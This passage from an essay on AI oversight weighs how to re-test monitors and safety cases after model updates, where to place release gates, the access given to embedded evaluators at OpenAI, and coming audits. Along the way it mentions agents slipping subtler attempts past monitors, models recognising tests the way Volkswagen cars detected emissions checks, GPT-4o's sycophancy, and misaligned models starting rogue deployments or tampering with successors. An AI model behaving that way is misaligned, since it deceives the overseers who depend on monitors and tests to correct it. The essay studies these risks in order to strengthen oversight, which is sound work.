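The company needs to revisit step 2 when it introduces a new monitor. New permissions require it to revisit step 4, and perhaps step 1 if the agent now meets different restrictions. Neither change has much effect on how quickly people respond, so the company can keep its old evidence for step 3.

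An update to the model itself affects more steps. Suppose the new agent makes only 100 attempts a month. Using the monitor's old catch rate of 95%, the company expects five attempts to go uncaught, down from ten. But that rate was measured on the old agent's attempts. If the new agent's attempts are subtler and the monitor catches only 80% of them, 20 go uncaught, twice as many as before the update. A faster agent might also do more damage in ten minutes, so step 4 needs to be reassessed.

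Reynolds also warns that evidence may look independent when it isn't, for instance because two systems descend from the same model. If the monitor runs on a copy of the agent's model, one update can change both.

The weak point in this approach is that somebody has to judge what an update affects before testing it, and people are not very good at this. OpenAI didn't foresee GPT-4o's sycophancy, and specialists didn't foresee emergent misalignment. So I think a company should still spot-check the steps it believes are unaffected. That takes much less work than starting again, and it could show the company that its judgement was wrong.

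### Where to put the gate

If a release test certifies so little, a company could keep it anyway, test earlier, or rely on continuous review, and each option has serious supporters.

If a model must pass an evaluation before release, a failure harms no customers. The requirement also forces someone to make a decision about a specific version on a specific date. After release, the company has users who depend on the model and revenue to lose, so it may resist withdrawing the model, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, and it can't withdraw a model whose weights it has published.

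Testing a model only at release is too late to prevent harm inside the company before then. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. A single test known in advance also encourages companies to prepare specifically for it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) mentions Volkswagen, whose cars polluted less when their software detected an emissions test. An AI model may detect a test even if nobody designed it to.

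Apollo Research therefore proposes that outsiders test models during training and internal deployment, when a misaligned model could start a rogue deployment or tamper with its successor. The testers could then examine the company's monitoring and procedures as well as the model. Tests of the finished model are also harder to trust without deeper access, because the model may recognize that it is being tested.

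An earlier gate tests a model that is still being trained, so a pass soon goes out of date, and a failure may concern behaviour that later safety training would have removed. A company that stopped training at every alarming checkpoint would hardly train anything, but if it excused them all as unfinished, the gate would never stop training.

I think this objection applies to certifying the model, but not to certifying the conditions around it. Even without a finished model, an outsider can check before a training run continues whether the sandbox is sealed, the monitor works and someone can stop the job quickly. These would also have been the right checks for Anthropic's hacking exercises.

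Continuing review avoids having to choose a single moment to assess a model. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment inside the companies, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a targeted investigation after any serious incident or material change. Vadlamani and colleagues want auditors to use statistics to continually estimate the risk that a system in use is breaking a stated limit. The scale of public use makes testing before release weak but helps continuing review, because a failure too rare to show up in a test may still happen every day in public use.

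By the time continuing review finds a harm, someone has already suffered it. Continuing review also shifts the burden of proof. When approval is required before deployment, the company must show that the model is safe enough to deploy. Under continuing review, the model stays in use until somebody shows that it isn't safe enough, and the two sides may disagree about what would show that. Vadlamani and colleagues recall the dispute over COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending. Journalists found that it wrongly flagged Black defendants more often, and the developer replied that it met a different definition of fairness. Without an agreed standard, an audit can end in a similar dispute rather than a decision.

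A company can reasonably use both testing beforehand and monitoring afterward, with the strictest tests before steps it can't reverse. These include publishing a model's weights and connecting a model of unknown hacking ability to the internet, even inside the company. For changes it can reverse within minutes, a quick check and close monitoring may be enough. But the company also has to consider whether it could reverse any harm the change causes. OpenAI could restore the old version of GPT-4o, for example, but it couldn't undo what a user had done on the new version's advice.

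### Safety cases that can expire

Continuing review needs something definite to review, and a safety case could provide it. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie a safety case to deployment "in a given context". If the context changes, because the model gets new tools or a new group of users, the company no longer has a safety argument that covers its deployment.

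A company could keep its safety case current by recording, for each claim, which version the evidence concerns and what result would disprove the claim. Suppose the claim is that a monitor catches at least 90% of planted attempts to get round restrictions, and staff plant new attempts every week. If the monitor catches only 84% one week, and the sample is large enough to take seriously, the claim has failed, and the company restricts the agent until the problem is fixed. Without an agreed consequence, the company may lower the threshold to 80% instead of fixing the problem.

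OpenAI's recent work with outsiders moves some way towards this. In its guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI advises evaluators to state which claim they designed their set-up to test, since the harness can change a model's performance. Apollo Research's assessment is built around four such claims, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes from the company's announcement:

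- Training did not reward models for subversion, meaning covert work against their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests and attempts at provocation do not bring out subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion while staff were using them.
- Monitoring would detect the reasoning behind subversion.

The claim about past training will remain true of that training, but the claim about staff use could become false within hours. Apollo Research's team will be there for four months, so someone else would have to keep checking after that.

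### Who gets the data and who can order a halt

The evaluators now entering OpenAI will see more than outsiders usually do. In September 2026 the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", and in November it named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls well short.

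Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessments are very narrow, that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo Research's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. Von Arx objects to such limits because employees tell evaluators about things the evaluators didn't know to ask about. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to give assessors more access over time, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

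Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can see the models' unedited reasoning, many old transcripts and the documents behind OpenAI's safety cases, but OpenAI decides whether to give it anything more and must approve the people Transluce sends. Transluce accepts no payment, controls its own report, and can tell the public what OpenAI refused. However, OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, and Transluce may not publish anything about models that only OpenAI's staff use.

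That last restriction is serious, because internal use is much of the reason for having assessors on site. The public could read a reassuring report about released models while Transluce knew of something alarming in an unreleased one. Transluce could still tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives the complete findings. In 2024, OpenAI gave that committee the authority to delay releases. A bad finding could therefore lead to a halt, but only through OpenAI itself.

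METR's part of the programme looks more independent in one respect. According to Mowshowitz, METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, with access to intermediate checkpoints, and will set its own priorities within the agreed limits. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the programme as a whole, since nobody forced OpenAI to do it, but doesn't think it keeps Altman's promise.

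Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on decisions. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board or another oversight body, and to a government body if that fails. They compare embedded evaluations with on-site inspections in banking, nuclear power and meat production.

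Wider audits are coming, but their terms are still loose. On September 29, six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that commits them to independent audits and stronger internal controls (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). In December they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to set minimum internal standards for technical safety controls by January 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The promises are voluntary and set no deadline for finishing the audits, which may begin before the standards are in place.

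Illinois's SB 315 is firmer on timing. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law. A yearly audit can establish whether a company followed its procedures, but it is much less likely to establish whether the model customers are using on a given day is safe.

The people with the best information about a model are mostly not the people with the power to stop it. Embedded assessors may see an unreleased model's reasoning but can't halt anything. The EU's AI Office can have a model withdrawn from the market, but it had to write to OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their summer incidents. The developer has both the information and the power, but also the most to lose from using them. A regulator could narrow this gap without running every test itself by requiring evaluators to send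 it any finding that defeats a claim in a developer's safety case.

### The earlier cases compared

The cases from 2025 and 2026 combine the four features of a laboratory test in quite different ways. In the table, "fixed version" applies to both the test and later use.

| Case | Controlled comparison | Fixed version | Chosen conditions | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's hacking evaluations | No, each model had a different scenario | During each run | The task, but not the network | No |
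| OpenAI's replay of old conversations | Yes, when two models get the same conversations | During the replay, but the product may change later | Partly, because earlier users wrote the inputs | Yes |
| Staged release of Claude Mythos Preview | No | No | Partly, through the choice of partners and permitted uses | No |
| A/B test of the GPT-4o update | Yes | Yes, until OpenAI withdrew it | No | No |
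| Cursor's online training | Yes, in its A/B tests, though perhaps over many versions | For about five hours | Only in the test suites | No |
| Developer's tests of a model that customers fine-tune | Sometimes | No, customers change it afterwards | Yes | Usually |
| METR's 2025 trials of AI coding tools | Yes, but weakened when developers held back tasks | No | Partly, because the tasks were real work | No |
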